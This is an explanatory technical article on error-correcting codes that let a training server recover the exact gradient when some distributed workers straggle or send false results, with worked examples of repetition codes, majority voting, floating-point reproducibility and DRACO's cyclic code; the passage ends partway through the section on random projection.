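# Error-correcting codes for gradient aggregation with Byzantine workers

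## Distributed training, Byzantine workers and error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes for gradient aggregation are methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a body of data. Each adjustment uses a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. Large training jobs split the gradient computation among many machines and add up the results. The codes come from communications engineering, where a sender adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can restore it if noise damages part of it. In training, the redundancy comes from having several machines compute the same piece of the gradient. The machine that collects the results uses this overlap to recover the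 correct total.

### One step of distributed gradient descent

In the simplest arrangement, one server holds the current model and divides the training data (or the batch of examples for this step) into n parts, one for each of n workers. It sends each worker its part and the model. Worker i computes the gradient on its part, called the partial gradient gᵢ, and sends it back. Each gᵢ is a vector with d entries, one for each parameter. The server adds the partial gradients to get the true gradient, g = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ, moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, and starts the next step with the new model. Many systems divide the sum by n and use the average, which changes only the length of the step.

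Suppose the correct partial gradients from five workers have the values 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2 in a single entry. The average is 2, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.2. An attacker who controls the fifth worker can change the average to −100. The other four values add up to 8, so the attacker sends −508, which makes the average (8 − 508)/5 = −100, and the parameter rises by 10. With n workers, the attacker can produce any average v by sending n·v minus the sum of the other values, and can do this in all d entries at once. Adding honest workers does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can send a number of larger magnitude. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, a coding scheme against false gradients, note that ordinary stochastic gradient descent fails to converge with even one such worker.

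### Why workers send false gradients

Some workers may belong to hostile people. Earlier large training runs over the internet admitted only approved contributors, but *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 72-billion-parameter language model was trained in a run that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. Participants sent compressed changes to the model after 30 local steps rather than single gradients. The update rule was a plain average of the selected participants' changes, so the project needed other protection against hostile ones. A validator scored submissions by how much they lowered the model's loss (its measured error) on small batches of data, and rescaled each submission relative to the median size. Rescaling defeats the −508 trick but doesn't stop an update of ordinary size that points the wrong way. To catch those updates, the project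 depended on the scores, which the validator computed for only a subset of participants in each round.

Hardware faults can also produce false gradients. In silent data corruption, a fault produces a wrong result and no error signal, so the software treats the wrong value as valid. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this value can pass through the gradients into the parameters while the loss looks normal. The paper also shows why one flipped bit can do so much harm. A computer stores a number as digits and an exponent, and a flip from 0 to 1 in exponent bit j multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, which is about four billion for j = 5. Small numbers have more zeros among the exponent bits, and gradients are mostly small numbers, so a flip tends to enlarge them.

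ByteDance has published the best recent count. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of the company's training jobs. That is roughly one incident per two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on a job with 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the incidents showed up as training failures. On one GPU, a multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Testing the hardware beforehand catches only some of these faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the devices and about 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after installation.

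Most of these errors are mild, though, and a broken chip normally distorts the gradient much less than a person who sends −508 on purpose. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, ran the same training on them and on healthy machines, and compared the gradients step by step. The worst deviation on any machine was about 5% of the length of the true gradient. These small errors still added up, so the models drifted towards different parameters, and on some machines the loss jumped during fine-tuning.

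### The threat model

Research on coded training mostly ignores this difference and assumes the worst case. A Byzantine worker may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. The name comes from Byzantine consensus, an older problem in which machines must agree on a value even though some of them send arbitrary messages. Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, argues that making no assumptions about the faulty machines is practical because the trusted part of a system often cannot predict what they will do.

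In the threat model that Chen and colleagues use, up to s of the n workers are Byzantine. The adversary controlling them has unlimited computing power and the entire data set, knows the training algorithm and every defence in it, and can coordinate all s messages. The server is honest. It has an upper limit for s but no list of the Byzantine workers, and it decides which worker computes which partial gradients. Coding depends on this control over assignment, which lets the server give the same part of the data to several workers and compare their answers. A server cannot do this when its workers are clients with private data.

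The aim is exact recovery, meaning that the server obtains the same gradient as it would if every worker were honest, whatever the s Byzantine workers send. Few other defences can offer this. If exact recovery holds at every step, training produces the same model as an honest run, and any proof that the honest run converges still applies.

A code that guarantees exact recovery requires several times as much gradient computation, which is a large overhead if faulty chips are the only threat. The monitoring system of Lei and colleagues slowed ByteDance's training by just 0.86%. However, it runs its checks on the machines it monitors, so a hostile owner could switch them off. The case for codes is therefore strongest where the server cannot trust the people who control the workers.

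### Erasures, errors and minimum distance

A message can be lost in a way the receiver can detect, called an erasure, or replaced by a false message that looks like any other, called an error. Suppose a sender transmits the number 7 twice. If one copy is lost, the receiver can use the other. If the copies arrive as 7 and 9, the receiver knows there is an error but can't tell which copy is correct. With a third copy, the receiver can take the majority value, which is correct as long as only one copy is false.

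A code is the set of sequences that an honest sender might transmit, which are called codewords. The distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, and the code's minimum distance D is the smallest distance between any two different codewords. Repeating a value r times gives D = r, because the codewords for two different values differ in all r positions.

A code with minimum distance D can restore any D − 1 erasures. Any two codewords differ in at least D positions, so after D − 1 positions are lost they still differ in at least one that remains, and only one codeword matches what the receiver has. Correcting errors requires more distance. If s positions are wrong, the received sequence is at distance s from the true codeword and at least D − s from every other. The true codeword is certain to be the nearest only if s < D − s, so s can be at most (D − 1)/2,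 rounded down. With five copies of a value, the receiver can recover from four erasures but only two errors. With two copies, it can recover from one erasure, and it can detect one error but not correct it.

Besides plain repetition, a code can gain distance by mixing several values into each position. By the Singleton bound, a code with n positions that carry k independent values has a distance D of at most n − k + 1. Codes that reach this limit are called maximum distance separable (MDS).

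For gradients, a position is one worker's whole message, which consists of d real numbers instead of bits. If the server compares messages for equality, two honest workers with the same task must return exactly the same digits. Ordinary training software does not ensure this, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. In at least one large system, ensuring it had little effect on training speed. Zheng and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the GPU routines and the order of communication in ByteDance's training, and the time per step changed by no more than 0.01%.

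### Gradient coding for stragglers

Researchers first used codes in gradient aggregation to handle erasures, the gradients missing when a worker answers too late or not at all. Such a worker is called a straggler, and a server that waits for all n workers runs at the speed of the slowest. In *Gradient Coding*, Tandon, Lei and colleagues (2017) measured 50 cheap virtual machines on Amazon's cloud and found that a few took up to five times as long as the rest to deliver a gradient. Open training makes the problem worse because workers can join and leave without warning, as privately owned consumer GPUs do in *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the internet.

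Their smallest example has three workers and three parts of the data, and tolerates one straggler. Each worker holds two parts, computes both partial gradients and sends a single combination of them:

- Worker 1 sends m₁ = g₁/2 + g₂.
- Worker 2 sends m₂ = g₂ − g₃.
- Worker 3 sends m₃ = g₁/2 + g₃.

Any two of these messages give the full sum g = g₁ + g₂ + g₃. If worker 3 is late, the server computes 2m₁ − m₂ = (g₁ + 2g₂) − (g₂ − g₃) = g. If worker 2 is late, m₁ + m₃ = g, and if worker 1 is late, m₂ + 2m₃ = g. The messages don't depend on which worker is late. Each worker sends one vector of d entries, as it would without a code, but computes two partial gradients instead of one.

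To tolerate any t stragglers among n workers, every part of the data must go to at least t + 1 workers. If only t workers hold a part, all of them may straggle, and the server then receives nothing that depends on it. Tandon and colleagues give two constructions that meet this minimum. One of them, fractional repetition, requires t + 1 to divide n. The workers form t + 1 groups, each group splits the whole data set into the same blocks, one per worker, and every worker sends the plain sum of the partial gradients from its block. Since t stragglers cannot remove all t + 1 copies of any block's sum, the server always receives at least one copy of each and can add them to get the full gradient.

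The other construction, cyclic repetition, works for any n. Worker i takes t + 1 consecutive parts starting with part i, wrapping round at the end, and sends a weighted sum of their gradients. The weights come from a random t × n matrix H whose rows each sum to zero. Each worker's list of weights, with zeros for the parts it does not hold, must lie in the null space of H. This space has n − t dimensions and contains (1, 1, …, 1) because the rows of H sum to zero. With probability 1, any n − t of the workers' lists span the space, so the server can combine the first n − t messages it receives into a sum with weight 1 on every partial gradient, which is g.

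On a real classification task with 10 to 30 cheap machines, the coded runs predicted unseen data better for the same training time than runs that ignored the slowest workers. Part of this advantage came from the optimizer. The coded runs recovered the exact gradient, so Tandon and colleagues could use Nesterov's accelerated method for them. They used ordinary gradient descent for the other runs because noisy gradients make Nesterov's method unstable.

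Nearly ten years later, much of the work has moved from the number of copies to the quality of the decoding. The weights that a server needs to decode a cyclic code can be large, and they magnify any inaccuracy in the messages, including the errors introduced by compressing gradients before sending them, as many systems now do. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (Ou-azzou, Kissami and Bergou, 2026) keeps the cyclic assignment but allows only the weights 0 and 1. With six workers and two stragglers, worker 1 holds parts 1 to 3, worker 2 holds parts 2 to 4, and so on round the circle. Workers 1 and 4 together cover every part once, as do workers 2 and 5, and workers 3 and 6. Two stragglers can break at most two of these pairs, so at least one pair is complete, and the server adds its two messages. In tests with 100 workers that sent only the largest 5% of the entries in each message, this code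 stayed within 0.022 of its uncompressed score, while training with the older real-weighted codes diverged.

Operators of the largest clusters handle slow machines without coding. *GUARD* (2026), a system for training runs on tens of thousands of GPUs, monitors the speed of each machine during training and tests machines offline. Operators probably avoid coding because a code for even one straggler doubles the gradient computation. Tandon and colleagues themselves recommended the method for cheap machines that spend most of their time on communication, where the extra computation adds little to the running time.

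### One false message in the three-worker code

Now let all three workers answer on time, but let worker 1 add an error e to its message. The server has three ways to decode:

| Messages used | Rule | Result if all are honest | Result if worker 1 adds e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2m₁ − m₂ | g | g + 2e |
| 1 and 3 | m₁ + m₃ | g | g + e |
| 2 and 3 | m₂ + 2m₃ | g | g |

With g₁ = 2, g₂ = 3 and g₃ = 4, the true sum is 9 and the honest messages are 4, −1 and 5. If worker 1 sends 10 instead of 4, the three pairs of messages give sums of 21, 15 and 9. The disagreement proves that at least one message is false, but not which one. If worker 1 is Byzantine, the true sum is 9. But the server would also receive 10, −1 and 5 if the true sum were 15 and worker 2 had sent −1 instead of 5, or if the true sum were 21 and worker 3 had sent 5 instead of 11. No decoder can distinguish these cases, because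 the messages are identical in all of them.

This outcome follows from the code's minimum distance, D. Honest messages always satisfy m₁ = m₂ + m₃, so the three positions carry two independent values and D is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The code can therefore correct one erasure or detect one error, but it cannot correct an error. More generally, if a code survives any t stragglers, two sets of messages that stand for different sums must differ in at least t + 1 positions, so the code contains enough information to correct t/2 errors, rounded down. Tolerating s Byzantine workers thus requires as much redundancy as tolerating 2s stragglers, with 2s + 1 workers computing each partial gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that exact recovery is impossible with less redundancy.

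Even when the workers' messages contain enough information to recover the correct gradient, the server still needs a practical way to compute it. The server knows which messages are missing when workers straggle, but it has to find the false messages when workers are Byzantine. Trying every possible set of Byzantine workers is impractical except in small systems. With 100 workers, five of them Byzantine, there are more than 75 million sets to try at every step of training. Much of the work on Byzantine gradient codes therefore consists of finding ways to assign data to workers that allow fast decoding.

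The schemes also require a large amount of repeated computation, and they differ in how much certainty they give up to reduce it. With an exact guarantee, the server recovers g at every step whatever the Byzantine workers do, as long as there are at most s of them. A high-probability guarantee allows a small chance of a wrong result, usually over random choices that the server makes and the attacker cannot predict, such as which workers share a task. With an approximate guarantee, the server is only sure to get a vector within some bounded distance of g. Rules such as the median or the trimmed mean, which replace the average and need no repeated work, aim for an approximate guarantee, with a bound that depends on how much the honest workers' gradients differ.

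## Repeated gradients and majority vote

The most direct defence against false gradients is to have several workers compute the same gradient and accept the majority's answer. John von Neumann used majority votes in 1956 to get reliable results from unreliable logic circuits, and DRACO, the scheme of Chen and colleagues, applies the idea to training. Their paper gives a general framework for coded training, proves the 2s + 1 minimum, and presents a simple code that reaches it.

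### Assignment, encoder and decoder

Three choices define a scheme in the DRACO framework:

- The assignment matrix A has a row for each of the n workers and a column for each of the n partial gradients. The entry in row j and column k is 1 if worker j computes gₖ, and 0 if it does not.
- The encoder Eⱼ is the rule by which worker j turns the partial gradients it has computed into a single message zⱼ with d entries.
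- The decoder D is the rule by which the server turns the n messages into one vector.

An honest worker sends zⱼ, while a Byzantine worker sends zⱼ + eⱼ, where eⱼ can be any vector. The replication factor r is the number of ones in A divided by n. Since there are as many partial gradients as workers, r is both the average number of workers per partial gradient and the average number of partial gradients per worker.

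Ordinary distributed training fits this description. Its assignment matrix has ones only on the diagonal, so r = 1. Each worker sends its one gradient unchanged, and the decoder takes the average. Replacing the average with a median changes the decoder but not r.

A scheme tolerates s Byzantine workers if

D(z₁ + e₁, …, zₙ + eₙ) = g₁ + … + gₙ

for all values of the partial gradients and all errors e₁, …, eₙ of which at most s are nonzero. This is exact recovery written as an equation.

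### Why 2s copies are too few

Suppose that only 2s workers compute g₁. Divide them into two teams of s workers, L and R, and keep all the other partial gradients fixed. Now compare two situations:

- The true value of g₁ is a. Team L is honest. Team R is Byzantine and sends exactly the messages that it would honestly send if g₁ were b.
- The true value of g₁ is b. Team R is honest. Team L is Byzantine and sends exactly the messages that it would honestly send if g₁ were a.

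In both cases, the server receives messages from L that fit a and messages from R that fit b. The remaining workers do not compute g₁, so their messages are also the same in both cases. The server must therefore give the same answer, but the true sums differ by a − b, so the answer is wrong in at least one case. If fewer than 2s workers compute g₁, the same argument works with smaller L and R. Every partial gradient therefore needs at least 2s + 1 workers, so r must be at least 2s + 1.

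The proof makes no assumption about the encoders or the server's computing power. Making random choices doesn't help the decoder, because its probabilities of being right in the two situations add up to at most 1, so in one of them the probability is at most 1/2. The bound also limits s, because at most n workers can compute any partial gradient. Therefore 2s + 1 ≤ n, and the honest workers must be in the majority. When n = 2s + 1, every worker computes the whole gradient, so using many machines gives no speedup.

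The argument assumes that the server learns about g₁ only from the workers. In *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2024) state the bound for a server that computes no gradients itself, and show that s + 1 copies are enough if the server computes a few.

### The repetition code

The simplest code that reaches the bound is fractional repetition, set up as if for 2s stragglers, with a majority vote as the decoder. It works in four steps:

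1. The server sets r = 2s + 1 and divides the n workers into n/r groups of r workers each, which requires that r divide n. It divides the n partial gradients into n/r blocks of r in the same way and gives each group one block.
2. Every worker computes all r partial gradients in its group's block and sends their sum.
3. In each group, the server picks the vector that more than half of the workers sent.
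4. The server adds the n/r winning vectors to get the full gradient.

The assignment matrix consists of r × r blocks of ones along the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere. Each group has at least s + 1 honest workers, who all send the same vector, so the s Byzantine workers lose the vote even if they are all in one group.

With n = 6 and s = 1, there are two groups of three. Let each gradient have two entries, with g₁ = (2, 1), g₂ = (3, 0) and g₃ = (1, −1) in the first block, and g₄ = (2, 2), g₅ = (4, −1) and g₆ = (1, 1) in the second. Worker 5 is Byzantine.

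| Worker | Computes | Correct sum | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁, g₂, g₃ | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 2 | g₁, g₂, g₃ | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 3 | g₁, g₂, g₃ | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 4 | g₄, g₅, g₆ | (7, 2) | (7, 2) |
| 5 | g₄, g₅, g₆ | (7, 2) | (−500, 2) |
| 6 | g₄, g₅, g₆ | (7, 2) | (7, 2) |

The winners are (6, 0) and (7, 2), and their sum (13, 2) is the true gradient. If worker 2 were also Byzantine, the server would still get the right answer, because each group would have two honest workers. But if workers 4 and 5 both sent (−500, 2), they would outvote worker 6, and the server would compute (−494, 2). Some later schemes use groups small enough for this to happen and rely on it being unlikely.

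To find the majority in a group, Chen and colleagues use a method that Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore invented in 1980 and that Moore describes in *A Linear Time Majority Vote Algorithm*. It avoids comparing every pair of messages, which would be slower because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, and each comparison may run through billions of entries. The server reads the messages once, keeping a candidate and a counter that starts at zero. When the counter is at zero, the next message becomes the candidate and the counter goes to 1. Otherwise, a message equal to the candidate raises the counter by 1 and a different message lowers it by 1.

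In a group of five with the messages 9, 7, 4, 7 and 7, the 9 becomes the candidate and the first 7 cancels it. The 4 then becomes the candidate and the second 7 cancels it. The last 7 remains as the result. Each cancellation removes two different messages, at most one of which is honest, so s false messages can cancel at most s of the s + 1 honest ones.

If no message has a majority, the method still ends with a candidate, which may be false. A second pass detects the lack of a majority by counting the candidate's votes. A computer-checked version by Filliâtre, in *Boyer and Moore's MJRTY algorithm (1980)*, needs at most two comparisons per message in total. The server's work is therefore proportional to n × d, the amount of data it receives.

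The vote can also identify Byzantine workers. If there are at most s of them, any worker in the minority must be Byzantine, so the server can exclude it from later steps, as Gupta and Vaidya do in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019).

### Convergence and cost

Exact recovery preserves convergence proofs because the coded run goes through the same sequence of models as a run with only honest workers. Both start with the same parameters, and the decoder returns the true gradient at each step, so both make the same updates. The proofs therefore need no new assumptions about the data or the attack, and they carry over for any training method that uses the workers only to compute a sum, including accelerated and variance-reduced methods. Proofs for median-based rules often require a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have,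 and researchers must adapt them to each training method.

Each worker computes r partial gradients instead of one, although its message stays the same length. Tolerating one Byzantine worker triples the computation, and tolerating five multiplies it by 11. In a test by Chen and colleagues with five Byzantine workers among 45, computing time rose from about 1.6 to 21 seconds per step. A cluster of 99 workers that tolerates five Byzantine workers is divided into nine groups of 11, and it computes gradients no faster than nine workers would without a code.

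The repetition code is least efficient when the number of Byzantine workers grows with the cluster. If the server must tolerate 10% of its workers being Byzantine, then r = 0.2n + 1 and the number of groups, n/r, stays below five however large n becomes, so adding machines barely speeds up training. The repetition code therefore suits a large cluster with a few Byzantine workers much better than an open network where a fixed share of the participants may be hostile.

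### Honest answers that differ

The vote works only if honest workers in the same group send identical vectors. Hofmeister and colleagues can assume this because they treat each gradient entry as one of a finite set of values, as it is in a computer's memory. But two honest machines can get different values for the same sum, because the order of the additions affects the rounding. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) give an example in *RepDL*, using the common 32-bit format: (0.5 + 10⁹) − 10⁹ gives 0, while 0.5 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) gives 0.5. Numbers near 10⁹ are 64 apart in this format, so adding 0.5 to one of them has no effect.

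GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. In some GPU programs, each processor adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, a technique called atomic addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, identifies this as a common reason why repeated gradient computations disagree. According to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, gradients can differ slightly by default even when the random seed, data and hardware are the same. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites measured differences of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per entry for two operations on an NVIDIA H100.

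Tiny differences between honest workers' messages can defeat the vote. Suppose two honest workers send 7.000001 and 7.000002, and a Byzantine worker then sends −500. The two honest messages cancel, and the one-pass method returns −500. A second pass would show that −500 has only one vote out of three, but the server would still have no winner. If it excluded workers whose messages lose the vote, it would also exclude honest ones.

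These differences are easier to remove on a single machine than across different machines. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same bits every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on different hardware. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but two deterministic machines can still give different results. One may compute a × b + c with a single rounding and the other with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that Nvidia has not documented.

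A server that controls its own cluster can avoid most of this by filling each group with identical machines running identical software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results under these conditions, but only for running trained models. For training, the DeepSeek engineers gave each processor on the GPU its own buffer and added the buffers in a fixed order. They report minimal overhead for their deterministic software as a whole. With less careful engineering, deterministic software can be much slower. *Kernel Contracts* cites a throughput loss of up to 37.9% for the deterministic version of one step in the gradient computation.

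If a group consists of identical machines, a design fault can produce the same wrong result on all of them, and that result then wins the vote. In open training, where participants use whatever hardware they own, the server may also not have enough identical machines to fill a group.

### Accepting answers that are close

The server could instead treat two messages as equal if they differ by at most some tolerance ε in every entry. The honest workers' 7.000001 and 7.000002 would then match, but a Byzantine worker could send the correct value plus ε, and the server may pick that message as the winner. With one Byzantine worker in each of s groups, the attacker can shift every entry of the full gradient by up to sε, in a direction of its choice, at every step. The model then departs from the honest run, and later gradients depend on the changed model. Ma and colleagues saw small errors from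 faulty machines add up in this way without any attacker. A convergence proof now has to allow for a persistent error, so the guarantee is approximate.

Grouping messages by closeness also does not always produce distinct groups. With ε = 0.1 and the messages 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, the middle message is within ε of both others, but those two differ by 0.16. The server needs an additional rule to choose among them, and the attacker can plan for that rule.

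How much harm an attacker can do depends on how small ε can be. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of tolerance for individual operations in *TAO*, a system for checking neural networks that run on other people's machines. One was a theoretical tolerance, the worst rounding error that the arithmetic standard allows. The other came from measured differences between four types of GPU and was 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models and similar networks. Attacks designed to stay within the theoretical tolerance succeeded in up to 2.4% of cases on an 8-billion-parameter language model, while none succeeded against the measured tolerance.

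This is good evidence for using tolerances to check a model's output, and the system added only 0.3% to that model's running time. Training is harder, since an attacker can gain a little at each of many thousands of steps. The measured limits are also unproven, because they describe the differences that appeared in the calibration runs.

### Making different machines agree

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made it possible to keep exact equality on mixed hardware by fixing every choice that affects rounding. Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a library that always adds in the same order and rounds basic functions, such as logarithms, correctly to the last digit. It produces the same bits on different CPUs and GPUs but supports only 32-bit numbers, while much of today's training uses shorter formats.

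*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same training job to several companies and gets the correct result if at least one is honest. When their results differ, a referee with little computing power settles the dispute. The companies first compare hashes, short fingerprints of the model's state, at a series of checkpoints. They then rerun the stretch where the hashes diverge, with more checkpoints, until they narrow the dispute to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, they repeat less than 6% of the training. Next they compare hashes of every operation within that step. The referee recomputes only the first operation on which they disagree, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Honest companies' results must match to the last bit, because any difference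 would trigger a dispute.

Their software library, RepOps, makes results match bit for bit by running operations in parallel only where this cannot affect rounding. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. The GPU may compute different entries at the same time, but it must add the terms of each entry in a fixed order. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. This version worked with 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per company.

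Donaghy and colleagues extended the library and used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) with 48 H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay any step of the training on an ordinary PC processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer and get the same bits. To make this possible, they fixed the order of the additions inside each GPU, the training data, and the sums that the machines exchange. The run used 8-bit arithmetic for speed but was still about five times slower than optimized software would have been. When both used 16-bit arithmetic on a single eight-GPU machine, the reproducible version was 12 times slower.

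In a coded system, this slowdown comes on top of the repeated work. A repetition code that tolerates one Byzantine worker already triples the computation, so a fivefold slowdown would bring the total to about 15 times that of ordinary training.

Much of the slowdown may be avoidable, because addition in a fixed order can still be fast. Adding 1,024 numbers from left to right takes 1,023 sequential steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, also fixes the order but takes only ten rounds. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, built this order into Triton, a widely used compiler for GPU programs. With the fixed order, 19 of 27 test programs on two recent Nvidia GPUs ran within 10% of their speed without it. They also wrote a checker that can prove, before a program runs, that two versions will return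 identical bits. When it does, the software can use the faster version without affecting the vote.

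## Cyclic codes that locate the Byzantine workers

The repetition code needs groups of 2s + 1 workers that send identical vectors, so 2s + 1 must divide n, and rounding differences can make a vote fail. In DRACO's second code, the cyclic code, every worker sends a different message instead of voting in a group, and the server uses all n messages together to identify the false ones. This code works for any n ≥ 2s + 1 and, like the repetition code, uses the minimum of 2s + 1 copies per gradient.

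Chen and colleagues introduce the idea with four workers, one of them Byzantine. Any two honest messages give the full sum, so the server could decode all six pairs and take the most common answer. This search is impractical in a large cluster, so the cyclic code replaces it with a small system of equations.

### One polynomial for all the messages

The workers and the partial gradients are both numbered from 0 to n − 1, and the gradients form a circle, so g₀ follows gₙ₋₁. Each worker computes 2s + 1 consecutive gradients and sends one weighted sum of them. With n = 5 and s = 1, worker 0 computes g₀, g₁ and g₂, and worker 3 computes g₃, g₄ and g₀.

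The weights are complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. Each corresponds to a point in the plane, and multiplying two of them adds their angles. Let ω be the complex number of length 1 at an angle of 360°/n. Its powers 1, ω, ω², …, ωⁿ⁻¹ are evenly spaced around a circle, and worker j gets the point ωʲ.

For each gradient gₖ there are n − 2s − 1 workers that do not compute it. Let pₖ(x) be the product of the factors (x − ωʲ) for those workers j. The weight of gₖ in worker j's message is pₖ(ωʲ), which is zero for exactly the workers that do not have gₖ. Worker j's whole message is then the value at x = ωʲ of a single polynomial:

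P(x) = g₀p₀(x) + g₁p₁(x) + … + gₙ₋₁pₙ₋₁(x)

The highest power in every pₖ is xⁿ⁻²ˢ⁻¹, with coefficient 1. The coefficient of that power in P is therefore g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁, which is the true gradient g. The server needs only this coefficient. Since P has n − 2s coefficients, any n − 2s correct messages determine P.

Chen and colleagues write this construction with matrices. They start from the n × n inverse Fourier matrix C, whose entry in row m and column j is ωᵐʲ/√n, so row m contains the mth powers of the workers' points, each divided by √n. The first n − 2s rows form a matrix C_L and the last 2s rows form a matrix C_R. The weight matrix is W = [Q 1]C_L, where row k of [Q 1] lists the coefficients of pₖ from the lowest power to the highest. The coefficient of the highest power is always 1. Solving the equations that make the unwanted weights zero gives the entries of Q. Column j of W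 contains the weights for worker j.

### The syndrome

The polynomial P has no powers above n − 2s − 1, so honest messages contain nothing from the last 2s rows of C. The server can test for this. For each m from n − 2s to n − 1, it computes

hₘ = y₀ + y₁ω⁻ᵐ + y₂ω⁻²ᵐ + … + yₙ₋₁ω⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᵐ

where yⱼ is the message it received from worker j. (The common factor 1/√n makes no difference here.) A term of P with the power xᵃ contributes a multiple of the sum of ω⁽ᵃ⁻ᵐ⁾ʲ over all workers j. Because a is smaller than m, these numbers point in evenly balanced directions round the circle and add up to zero. Honest messages therefore give hₘ = 0 for all 2s values of m, whatever the gradients are.

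If Byzantine workers add errors eⱼ to their messages, hₘ is the sum of eⱼω⁻ᵐʲ over those workers. Coding theorists call the 2s values hₘ the syndrome. It depends on the errors and on which workers added them, but not on the gradients.

### Five workers, one of them Byzantine

With n = 5 and s = 1, the angle of ω is 72°. Working out the products gives worker j's message as

ω²ʲ × [(0.69 − 2.13i)gⱼ + 3.62gⱼ₊₁ + (0.69 + 2.13i)gⱼ₊₂]

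with the indices wrapping round after 4. Take the five gradients from the first example of an attack, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2, whose sum is 10, and let worker 3 add 100 to its message.

| Worker | Computes | Correct message | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | g₀, g₁, g₂ | 12.93 − 2.13i | 12.93 − 2.13i |
| 1 | g₁, g₂, g₃ | −4.47 + 5.88i | −4.47 + 5.88i |
| 2 | g₂, g₃, g₄ | 4.90 − 8.20i | 4.90 − 8.20i |
| 3 | g₃, g₄, g₀ | 3.09 + 9.51i | 103.09 + 9.51i |
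| 4 | g₄, g₀, g₁ | −7.40 − 8.00i | −7.40 − 8.00i |

The syndrome has two values, h₃ and h₄. If worker j adds an error e, then h₃ = eω⁻³ʲ and h₄ = eω⁻⁴ʲ. Dividing h₄ by h₃ cancels e and leaves ω⁻ʲ, a clockwise turn of j × 72°. Here h₃ = 30.9 + 95.1i and h₄ = −80.9 − 58.8i. Their ratio is −0.81 + 0.59i, a clockwise turn of 216°, or 3 × 72°, so worker 3 added the error.

The server discards that message and needs only three of the remaining four. It multiplies the messages from workers 0, 1 and 2 by 0.138 + 0.425i, −0.585 − 0.425i and 0.447, respectively, and adds the results to get the leading coefficient of P, which is 10. These multipliers depend only on which workers the server uses.

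### The decoder for several Byzantine workers

Real messages have d entries, and up to s of them may be false. The general decoder works in five steps:

1. The server draws a random vector f with d entries, each from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. It multiplies each message by f, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which reduces every message to a single number.
2. It computes the 2s syndrome values from these n numbers.
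3. It solves s linear equations for a rule that links each syndrome value to the s values before it.
4. It uses the rule to extend the syndrome to a full list of n values and applies the inverse Fourier transform. The result has one number per worker, and any worker whose number is not zero is Byzantine.
5. It discards those workers' messages and combines the others to get g, one multiplier per message.

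The third step works because a sum of s geometric sequences always obeys a fixed recurrence. Suppose there are two Byzantine workers, with u and v as the inverses of their points. Then hₘ = Auᵐ + Bvᵐ, where A and B are their projected errors, and therefore

hₘ₊₂ = (u + v)hₘ₊₁ − uvhₘ

The server knows four values of h, which gives two such equations for the two unknown coefficients, u + v and −uv. For s Byzantine workers, the coefficients come from the polynomial whose roots are the inverses of their points, which Chen and colleagues call the location polynomial. If fewer than s workers are Byzantine, the equations can have many solutions, but they prove that each one extends the syndrome to the same, correct list.

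The extended list is the Fourier transform of the projected errors. The server cannot observe n − 2s of the list's n values directly because the honest messages obscure them, so it computes them with the recurrence. This is possible only because at most s of the errors are nonzero.

### Why location succeeds "with probability 1"

The random vector saves the server from repeating the location steps for each of the d entries. A fixed vector would be unsafe. For example, if the server added up the entries of each message, a Byzantine worker could add 1 to one entry and subtract 1 from another, and its projected error would be zero.

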